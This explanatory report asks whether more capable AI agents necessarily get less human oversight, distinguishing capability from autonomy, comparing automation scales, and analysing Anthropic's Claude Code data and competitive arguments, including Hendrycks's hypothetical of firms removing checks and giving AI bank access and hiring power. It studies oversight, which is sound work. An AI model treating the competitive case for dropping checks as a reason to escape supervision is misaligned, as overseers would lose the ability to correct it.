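# Do more capable AI systems necessarily get less human oversight?

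## The claim that more capable systems get less oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is everything people do to check, correct or stop an AI system before, while or after it acts. The subject has grown with the spread of AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by running code, browsing the web, sending messages and operating other software. A chatbot's user reads its answer before anything happens, but an agent may have already sent an email by the time anyone reads it.

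Many forecasts about agents assume that people will check them less as they improve. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests, states that as agents become more capable and get broader access to tools, people become less able in practice to monitor, understand and correct them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a chair of the International AI Safety Report, said at India's AI Impact Summit in 2026, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Bengio's remark links reduced oversight to autonomy and doesn't mention capability. The survey attributes it to both capability and access to tools, and a person has to grant that access.

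A prediction that AI systems will complete month-long projects by some date is about capability. To predict that nobody will supervise those projects, a forecaster must also assume that people will respond to the new ability by stepping back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that models can work for much shorter stretches in practice than their measured capability might suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. The ratio between these figures isn't meaningful, because METR's estimate measures human labour and the Claude Code figures measure elapsed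 time. Anthropic still interprets the gap as a deployment overhang, meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than they get.

### Capability, autonomy and oversight

Capability is what a system can do in tests, such as how hard a programming problem it can solve. Autonomy is how much people let the system decide and do without them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and an agent with low autonomy as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints.

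The everyday word "autonomous" can mean either that a machine is able to act alone or that it is permitted to. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's capacity to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Neither guarantees the other. For example, NASA's early Mars rovers could act autonomously but seldom got to do so fully, because failure would have been so expensive that NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. The paper calls this under-reliance. It calls the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust.

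An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's permission to do it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on this comparison, built for the oil company ExxonMobil. Assessors first rate what a system is technically able to do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then decide separately how much of that autonomy to allow, considering the possible harm, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. The company has already held one data engineering agent below the level its abilities would support.

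An agent's permissions also do not fully determine how independently it works. Anthropic describes autonomy as an "emergent characteristic of a deployment", which depends on the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the design of the product. An agent may still keep stopping to ask questions after a user switches off every approval prompt.

Researchers often lose the distinction between autonomy and capability when they measure them. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed methods for evaluating agents and found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Anyone who measures autonomy this way will find that it rises with capability, because the same score is used for both.

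### Three versions of the claim

In this report, "coupling" is the claim that rising capability increases autonomy and reduces oversight. People who assert it may mean any of three things. The conceptual version is that greater capability entails greater autonomy. The technical version is that some abilities can be used only with no person in the loop. The economic and social version is that firms and individuals tend to check better systems less because of cost, competition or habit.

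The conceptual version is false, and familiar machines are enough to show it.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A grammar checker that suggests corrections | A thermostat; a modern passenger lift |
| **High capability** | A chess engine that a player consults only for analysis | NASA's Perseverance rover during its landing on Mars |

Greater capability does not always bring autonomy. A chess engine plays better than any human, but a player who uses it only to review finished games still decides what to make of its evaluations. The converse claim, that autonomy takes much capability, is also false, since a thermostat can run the heating for years without anyone approving each change.

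A defender of the claim could object that the thermostat is a capable system, since Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with an "admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness within its limited task. If capability means competence at the job in hand, the thermostat does belong in the bottom row. But the chess engine stays where it is under either definition, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same point about current software, arguing that a developer can take an agent that scores well on benchmarks and require it to consult its user before every action.

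Commercial products already differ in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) catalogues 30 agents, most of which run on the same few model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Chat assistants typically carry out one set of actions, then wait for the user's next message. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, carries out its instructions from start to finish, and the user has no easy way to steer it while it works. The comparison is rough, because the products also differ in their tools and in the software around the model, and the index is based on public documentation, not experiments. Even so, differences in the underlying models can hardly explain all the variation in oversight.

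The technical version of the claim is true, within limits. Perseverance's descent to the Martian surface in February 2021 took about seven minutes, and a radio signal from Mars took more than 11 minutes to arrive, according to NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*. By the time the mission team heard that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, the rover was already on the ground. The distance made supervision impossible, regardless of the rover's skill. A less capable rover would also have had no human help on the way down, and would probably have landed worse. Capability determined whether the mission was worth attempting. Engineers could closely direct the early rovers because a rover driving across a plain can wait for a signal.

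Speed creates similar cases on Earth. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review many such systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the defensive exceptions, which include operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on military installations. An operator cannot authorise each shot during a missile barrage, but can watch the system and halt it. The department has an update to the directive pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

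For AI agents, the usual technical argument concerns the length of their tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. This impossibility is weaker than the one on Mars. A person could approve two thousand actions one at a time, but doing so would be slow and dull and would cancel most of the benefit of having the agent. The obstacle is therefore largely economic, as it is in much of what is presented as the technical argument.

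The counterexamples do not refute the weaker claim that more capable systems tend to get less oversight. A chess engine that only gives advice shows that people can withhold autonomy from a capable system, but not how often they will. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates capability from autonomy but describes the two as correlated. It says that capabilities "unlock" new ways of working with AI "but do not determine them". If each better model raises the maximum level of autonomy, as it does in the ExxonMobil procedure, cost and competition may push people towards that maximum every time.

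The history of the lift gives some support to both sides. Manufacturers had a driverless lift by 1900, according to a broadcast carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), but passengers who found no operator inside walked straight out. The broadcast presents a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators, which cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, as the turning point. On this account, people accepted driverless lifts some 45 years after they became possible, and did so because of a labour dispute. But lifts do now run without operators, so someone who believes that more capable systems tend to get less oversight can argue that the change was merely slow.

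### Approval, monitoring and review

Oversight takes several forms, and one can increase while another decreases. A programmer working with a coding agent, for example, can approve each file edit or command before the agent carries it out, monitor the agent as it runs and stop it when it goes wrong, or review the finished code before using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends mixing such forms according to how risky and how reversible an action is, and relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable.

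Products already combine different forms of oversight. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the agents that programmers run from a command line ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents have a "watch mode" that lets users follow critical actions live. Twenty document some way to pause or stop the agent, but four that act autonomously document none, which makes watching them much less useful.

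Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving its actions more often than newcomers did, but also interrupted it more often. The company interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent. That seems plausible, though the company concedes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more interruptions regardless of how closely users were watching.

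Bengio's remark at the summit is close to true by definition if "oversight" means approval, because an agent with more autonomy asks for approval less often. The remark can be false for other forms of oversight. A company might let an agent work all night without asking for approval and have two engineers review the result in the morning, where previously one engineer had clicked "yes" all afternoon without reading much. Effective oversight, the kind that catches errors, has probably improved in that example, even though a study that counted only approvals would show a collapse.

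### What a fair test would need

The claim is that the same people will check a system less when it is replaced by a better one. A fair test would follow the same users on the same task before and after a better model replaces the old one, holding fixed their experience, the product's default settings and the difficulty of the work. It would record all three forms of oversight. Ideally, the researchers would assign the old and new models at random without telling users which one they had, so that users responded to the model's performance rather than its publicity.

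Data from ordinary use falls well short of this, for reasons Anthropic acknowledges. People grow more comfortable with a tool over months of use, whether or not the model improves. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the apparent growth in trust may only reflect users getting around to changing that setting. Users may also bring more ambitious tasks. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and because new users are warier, their arrival can keep the average level of oversight steady while each user supervises less. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, which shortens its unattended runs even if nobody is supervising it more closely. The product also changes from day to day.

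One of Anthropic's own figures shows how easily these things mislead. Between August and December 2025, the number of times its staff intervened in an average Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It looks like coupling caught in the act. But the number of interventions depends on two quantities, roughly like this:

interventions = errors that need correcting × share of those errors that people catch

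Interventions fell by 39 per cent. The same drop would occur with no loss of oversight if the agent made 39 per cent fewer errors and the staff caught the same share as before. To distinguish this from a loss of oversight, researchers would have to measure how much the staff looked at, or plant errors and count how many the staff caught. The staff also had four more months of practice by December.

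The release of a new model is the closest thing to a natural experiment, since the model changes overnight and its users mostly do not. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended purely on capability, the longest unattended runs would have jumped at each release, but they lengthened smoothly. This counts against an immediate response to capability, but it is weaker evidence against a delayed one, because users need time to notice that a model has improved, and a lag of several weeks would smooth out the jumps.

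Holding task difficulty fixed also has a drawback, because people who get a better model often give it harder work. They might check the old tasks less but check the new ones as closely as they used to check the old ones, leaving their total effort unchanged. A controlled test would then show less oversight of the better model, even though the firm's timesheets showed no drop in time spent checking. Both results would be correct, so a forecaster would need to decide which one the forecast was about.

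Selection bias is harder to remove. Organisations tend to deploy AI systems where they already trust them, and systems they distrust leave no deployment records. Under the ExxonMobil procedure, an application whose risks remain unacceptable even with full human control cannot be used in its current form. Anyone who surveys only deployed systems therefore misses the cases where distrust was strongest and will overestimate how readily organisations let capable systems run. The available data is also weighted heavily towards software engineering, which made up nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic saw through its API in early 2026. Software is unusually easy to test, so people can more safely reduce oversight early.

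Selection also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a firm uses AI for ten jobs of equal size, and its staff check half of the system's actions in each. When a better model arrives, they cut checking to 30 per cent in all ten. The new model is also good enough for five riskier jobs of the same size that the firm had previously refused to automate, and there the staff check everything. Average checking across the fifteen jobs rises to 53 per cent, even though it fell in each of the original ten. If the five new jobs had instead been trivial ones that nobody checks, such as sending meeting reminders, the average would have dropped to 20 per cent. Most observers would have blamed complacency, although adding the unchecked jobs caused a good deal of the fall.

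## What scales of automation measure

Most researchers who study whether people give better machines more freedom measure that freedom on a numbered scale. Each level divides a task differently between a person and a machine. On some scales, but not others, a higher level also requires a more capable machine.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater robots from a distance. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such demanding work. The levels on their scale were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without such a robot.

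Suppose that a pipe on the seabed is leaking, and a robot can close any of a dozen valves. The ten levels would work like this:

| Level | What happens when the pipe leaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator studies the camera picture, chooses a valve and closes it by remote control. |
| 2 | The computer lists every valve the robot could close. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to three valves. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one valve. |
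| 5 | The computer recommends a valve and closes it if the operator approves. |
| 6 | The computer announces its choice and closes the valve after 30 seconds unless the operator vetoes it. |
| 7 | The computer closes a valve, then always tells the operator. |
| 8 | The computer closes a valve and tells the operator only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer closes a valve and decides for itself whether to tell the operator. |
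| 10 | The computer closes a valve and ignores the operator. |

From level 4 upwards, the computer picks the valve. These levels differ only in whether the operator has to consent, has time to object, or is told about the decision at all. The same program, with the same accuracy, could run at level 4 or level 10. The lowest levels do differ in how much help the software gives, but even there, a program that can recommend one valve could be set to show the full list instead.

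A higher level therefore means, by definition, that the human has less say, but not that the computer is more capable. The scale also covers only part of oversight. Level 6 assumes that the operator is following the computer closely enough to stop it, but, as Johnson and colleagues point out, the original table has no stop function. No level includes later review, so an engineer who inspects the pipe the next morning may catch a mistake, but the inspection doesn't change the level. Level 5 also doesn't distinguish an operator who approves everything unread from one who checks each recommendation against the camera picture.

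The original table ran to three pages, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as closing a valve, rather than a whole operation like running an oil field. Later researchers condensed the table into a short list and applied it to whole systems. Sheridan eventually remarked that the levels had "been taken more seriously than were expected".

Sheridan and Verplank also made a prediction that fits poorly with coupling. They expected artificial intelligence to replace some of what people did as it became more sophisticated, but thought that "greater need and demand will be placed upon other human functions".

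### Four stages of a task

A single level doesn't describe a machine well if it does one part of a job alone and leaves the rest to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed giving a separate level to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. For the leaking pipe, these stages would be filming the seabed, locating the leak, choosing a valve and closing it. They meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far.

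A system can be highly automated at some stages and not at others. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes pressure in air traffic control to let software watch the traffic, spot a developing collision and alert the controller. Such a system would be highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, but automation of the last two stages would be low because the controller would still decide what to do and radio the pilots. A computer-controlled milling machine has roughly the opposite profile, because an engineer designs the part and chooses the cuts, and the machine then cuts the metal unaided. An average across the four stages could hide this difference by giving both systems the same middling score.

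The stages matter for oversight because automation can increase in the early ones while people still make every decision. In the air traffic example, the controller has as much authority as before but depends on the software to notice a problem. If the software misses one, the controller doesn't know there is a decision to make. Even when it gives a warning, Sheridan asks whether the controller will have time to drop another task, understand the situation and contact the aircraft.

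Shortlists raise a similar difficulty. Johnson and colleagues ask whether a computer that filters the options has less autonomy than one that selects among them, if the person has no other way to learn the options. At level 3 in the pipeline example, the shortlist might omit the right valve without the operator knowing. At level 7, the operator learns immediately which valve the computer closed and can reopen it. If a wrongly closed valve does little harm, the operator may have better control at level 7 than at level 3, although the higher level would seem to give the operator less.

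### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. Carmakers, regulators and journalists use them. The levels depend on whether a person or the system does each part of the driving, and where.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Where the system may operate |
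|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

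The largest change for oversight comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself for an hour, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away but must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within its permitted conditions, such as one part of a city in good weather.

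A car's automation level describes the role its maker designed the system to play, not how well the system drives. Suppose a level 2 car can handle motorways, roundabouts and heavy rain, while a level 4 shuttle drives slowly around a business park and stops unnecessarily for plastic bags. The car drives much better, but its maker requires a person to watch it. The shuttle doesn't need one because its route is easy and it can stop safely by itself.

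The levels depend partly on ability. A level 3 system has to recognise when it needs the driver, and a level 4 system has to reach a safe stop unaided. But these requirements apply only within the permitted conditions, and a maker can meet them by choosing easier conditions. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. They give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition for driverless vehicles. The entrants were meant to be fully autonomous on the course, but might have been far from autonomous on a trip to buy groceries.

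It is hard to tell a vehicle's level of automation by watching it. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reports that engineers could use existing measures of autonomy only while designing or testing a system, and that none was based on observed behaviour. The paper proposes one that is, partly because armed forces would like to identify an opponent's autonomous systems.

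### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues define an AI agent's autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate their five levels with a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. The model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same at all five levels.

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises documents on request and completes lines of code.
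- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent runs the project and asks which areas to explore further. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but can't take over.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It might need a password, or confirmation of the report's format.
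- At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent delivers the finished report, and the user can read a log of its activity or shut it down, but can't redirect it.

The word "approver" is a little misleading, because someone who permits each action before the agent takes it is an operator on this scale. An approver gives permission much less often. As of June 2025, the scale's creators placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

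The roles cover only what people do while the agent is working. An observer who checks every citation in the finished report may catch more errors than an approver who supplied two passwords and skimmed the summary.

### Performance and autonomy in "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues designed their scale to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They give a system separate ratings for performance and autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent summarise as follows:

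| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Tool: a person controls the task and automates minor parts of it |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant: the AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals |
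| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Expert: the AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous |

A system's two ratings can come from different rows. The chess engine that a player consults only after a game would rate 5 for performance and 2 for autonomy. The "consultant" here is the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the user. The performance scale also distinguishes narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones.

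Morris and colleagues hold that an AI system's capability sets the highest level of autonomy available but does not determine which level people choose. Feng and colleagues object to earlier frameworks that associate powerful capabilities mainly with higher levels of autonomy. They argue that a more powerful model also makes a better assistant at level 1, and that a fairly weak agent can work alone if its task is simple and well defined.

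The disagreement largely disappears for any single task. An agent's skill at filing tax returns limits how much freedom a person can sensibly give it to file them, and better models raise that limit. No single limit applies to all tasks, because sorting email into folders takes much less skill than filing taxes.

### Objections to levels

The US military spent years trying to turn scales like these into plans for developing new equipment. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the studies behind this effort were "counter-productive". The board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, thought that levels focused attention on the computer instead of on how it works with its operator. A presentation by the board recommended that the Department of Defense "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

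The board complained that the armed forces underused automation that already worked, including automatic take-off and landing and a drone's ability to return to base after losing contact, so it was not hostile to autonomy. It blamed the underuse partly on operators' lack of trust. This underuse is a military example of what Anthropic later called a deployment overhang.

One of the board's objections, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, was that readers mistake the levels for "scaffolds of increasing difficulty". Reprints of Sheridan and Verplank's list encourage this mistake, since they often label level 1 "low" and level 10 "high". Level 5 then looks like an unfinished level 10, even if it is the best arrangement for the job. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that research sponsors can come to believe that "all we need is more autonomy". Coupling seems natural to anyone who thinks of progress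 as moving up the levels, because the highest level involves no people.

The board also objected that one level can't describe a whole mission, in which many functions run at once and the division of labour keeps changing. The same is true of a coding agent that reads files freely, asks before editing them and can't publish anything to a live website. If its owner lets it edit files without asking but starts checking its test results by hand, the agent has more autonomy in one respect and more oversight in another, and a single level can't show both changes.

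Such shifts can be dangerous when the people in charge miss them. Sheridan describes the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot, trying to descend faster, selected an autopilot mode that started a climb instead, then disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle switched to a mode that no longer controlled the plane's speed, and none of the three pilots watching noticed. The plane slowed, came in too low and hit a sea wall. A label for the aircraft's overall level of automation would not have helped the crew, who needed to know what the autothrottle was doing at that moment.

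Defenders of levels can reasonably answer the complaint about climbing by arguing that designers have no reason to aim for the top if the best level is often in the middle. Sheridan reprints the scale in the same article, this time with nine levels, and uses it to argue that controllers and pilots have more options than being in or out of the loop. Sheridan writes that much research implies an intermediate level is best. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) similarly describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what is happening.

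The U.S. Air Force has tried to accommodate shifts in control during a task by keeping levels but making them flexible. In its vision of future systems, each function can have its own level, and control passes between the airman and the machine as circumstances change. This is closer to what Sheridan and Verplank intended, since their table described one decision at a time.

Critics also object that automating one function changes the work around it, so people and machines can't simply swap tasks while everything else stays the same. Flexible levels don't fully answer this objection. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, but Johnson and colleagues argue that dividing a task into four stages still ignores how its parts depend on one another. The objection is sound, but it is mainly a reason not to design a system from a scale alone.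 A level can still usefully describe who controls one function at one moment. A level for a whole product is a rough summary, and a forecast that agents will soon "reach level 5" means little unless the forecaster names the functions.

### Which scales build coupling in

A scale of automation has a link between capability and autonomy built in if replacing a system's model with a better one would raise the system's level of autonomy, even when its permissions, its instructions and its user's habits stay the same.

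On several scales, a system's level doesn't change just because the system performs better. This is true of Sheridan and Verplank's scale from level 4 upwards, since a better choice of valve doesn't change who has to approve it. It is true of the four-stage model if designers rate what each stage is allowed to do. It is also true of the SAE levels, because a level 2 car that drives better stays at level 2 until its maker changes the human driver's role. The same applies to the four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which runs from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act with no human involvement. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, better performance would raise the performance rating but not the autonomy rating, although it might raise the ceiling on autonomy.

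All these scales leave open how capability relates to autonomy, so a researcher can use them to find out whether more capable systems get more autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 scale for AI agents does combine capability and oversight, so that a higher level means more capability and less oversight. It adapts the SAE levels, but Lassiter and Bent class it among the measures of autonomy that rely on capability benchmarks. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, a level 2 agent "can conduct" a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control, and a level 5 agent "is able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". An agent that could do everything, but whose employer approved each action, would not fit any level, because its ability would put it at the top and its supervision near the bottom. An evaluator who went by ability would rate it at level 5 and wrongly record a loss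 of oversight.

Feng and colleagues' five roles pass the test, since their worked example keeps the model fixed while the user's role changes. Their proposed method for assigning an agent to a level is less clear-cut. Evaluators would first have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help, and place it at level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. Otherwise they would add the help an approver gives, then the help a consultant gives, and so on until the agent reached that rate. The level would be the minimum user involvement the agent needed.

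An agent could fail the first round because it lacked the skill, or because its developer had made it wait for permission and nobody was there to give it. With a better model, the unskilled agent would need less help and its level would rise, even if its users supervised it exactly as before.

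## The view that competition removes oversight as systems improve

If autonomy does rise with capability in practice, competition is the usual explanation. On this view, a firm is free to keep checking its AI systems but can't afford to once its rivals stop. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are slow and expensive compared with the AI systems they check.
2. As a system improves, the people checking it find fewer errors and account for more of the remaining time and cost.
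3. A firm or army that drops the checks therefore gains an advantage over those that keep them.
4. Competitors that keep the checks must drop them too or lose ground.
5. Human checks therefore disappear as systems improve.

On this view, every manager in an industry could prefer careful checking and still abandon it for fear of falling behind competitors who check less.

### Why checks cost more as systems improve

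*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, makes the fullest case that people become a burden as AI systems improve. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that developers should build AI as a tool rather than an agent. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. A person would still have to act on such a system's advice, however clever it became. Gwern replies that people who used agents would outcompete people who used tools.

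The economic part of the reply rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would cut the total from 70 minutes to 60, or by 14 per cent. If a better agent does the job in 5 minutes, dropping the check cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5, and the firm works three times as fast. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed.

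As systems improve, human involvement can also start to make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which players consult chess programs during the game. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, they increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

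The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 per cent of an agent's errors but spoils one job in every hundred. If the agent gets ten jobs in a hundred wrong, the reviewer prevents eight failures and causes one. If a better agent gets only one in a hundred wrong, the reviewer prevents 0.8 failures on average and still causes one, so the firm would do better without the review.

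Oversight can remove the reason for buying an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that it can undermine agents' "core value proposition", which is the ability to operate autonomously. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds the same problem in the law on human agents, such as lawyers and company directors. A client who controls a lawyer's every step has gained little by hiring one. The law still keeps some oversight by requiring human agents to act honestly, stay within their authority and tell their clients about important facts. Kolt adds that it is unclear how to apply this duty to inform to an AI agent, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what one "knows".

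These arguments are strongest against requiring human approval. Amdahl's law applies only when the work has to wait for the check. Two reviewers could keep up with the five-minute agent by inspecting finished jobs while it worked on new ones. Each customer would wait ten minutes longer, but the agent would complete as many jobs a day as before. That delay would be unworkable in high-frequency trading but would hardly matter for a tax return. The firm would still have to pay the reviewers, but it could spend less by checking only a sample of jobs.

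One of Gwern's military examples shows the difference between approving a system's actions and reviewing them. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only after the fact. Officers would no longer approve strikes beforehand, and their review would come too late to protect anyone hit by mistake.

The claim that checks lose value as errors become rarer also assumes that each error does about as much harm as before. That won't be true if firms give better systems riskier work. A check is worth having whenever it prevents losses greater than its cost, so an agent that used to misfile one email in ten and now mishandles one payment in a thousand may need more checking than before.

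### The argument that acting makes AI more intelligent

Gwern also argues that an AI limited to giving advice will be less intelligent, so a firm using one would lose quality as well as speed. The essay uses "action" broadly, to include a neural network choosing which part of an input to focus on, how long to work on a problem and which examples to learn from. Networks that can make these choices tend to outperform those that can't.

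AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool. But agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

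This is a good argument for training AI systems to act, but most of the actions it describes take place inside the system or during training, like AlphaGo's practice games, which affected nobody. A developer could train a model in a similar way and still make it ask permission before every purchase.

Oversight would hold back a system's intelligence mainly if the system had to learn by acting in the real world. An agent that improves its sales emails by tracking which ones get replies will learn faster if it can send 10,000 a day than if a person has to approve each one.

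### What happens to careful firms

Checks could disappear from an industry even if most firms wanted to keep them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates, even without genes, wherever three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI agents, but they could also apply to firms' habits of oversight. Firms differ in how much they check, and they tend to keep their own habits or copy those of successful rivals. It is an open question whether firms that check less grow faster.

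Hendrycks tells a hypothetical story in which AI systems get less human oversight as they become more capable. People check AI outputs carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct them, companies remove the checks to save effort. They then give their systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose to their competitors.

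Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect strict human oversight to put a company at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make it uncompetitive. Neither paper measures this disadvantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument but draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it adds little independent support.

Hendrycks's main evidence is the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, which made them more capable and harder to understand. This history shows that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that people have stopped checking, because someone who doesn't know how a program chose its answer can often still test whether the answer is right.

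The size of the disadvantage matters because selection can be slow. Suppose firms that check everything and firms that check nothing each start with half of a market, and the careful firms grow by 10 per cent a year while the others grow by 20 per cent. After ten years, the careful firms would still have about 30 per cent of the market and would be 2.6 times their original size. A single reckless firm is enough to put unsupervised AI into the world, and for some dangers that may be an unacceptable risk. But oversight disappears across an industry only if the careful firms copy the others or fail, which would take a large or long-lasting advantage.

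Firms can also lose out to competitors by checking too little. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital to show how little time fast trading leaves for people to intervene. In August 2012, faulty software cost Knight more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and a rival acquired the firm the following year. Traders still didn't go back to approving every order by hand, so the example partly supports both sides.

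Rare disasters are harder for a market to deal with, because a firm may drop a worthwhile check years before it learns what the check was worth. Suppose a check costs 1 per cent of a firm's annual revenue, and without it the firm would have a 5 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing half a year's revenue. The check is worth two and a half times what it costs. Yet a firm that dropped it would have a 77 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for five years, while earning higher profits than rivals that kept it.

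Competition helps even less when someone else bears the loss, as with pollution, a comparison Hendrycks also makes. The argument therefore applies to costly errors that are rare or harm outsiders. It is much weaker when errors are frequent and obvious and the firm responsible has to pay for them.

### Regulation and institutions that stop needing people

Governments often regulate when competition leaves everyone worse off. If the law requires every firm to keep a human check, no firm can gain by dropping it. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could restrain selection, but thinks this would require coordination on an unprecedented scale.

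The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Gardhouse and colleagues find several gaps in this protection. Many agents may not count as high-risk. A maker can meet its duty by specifying oversight measures for the business that uses the system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige that business to carry them out. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

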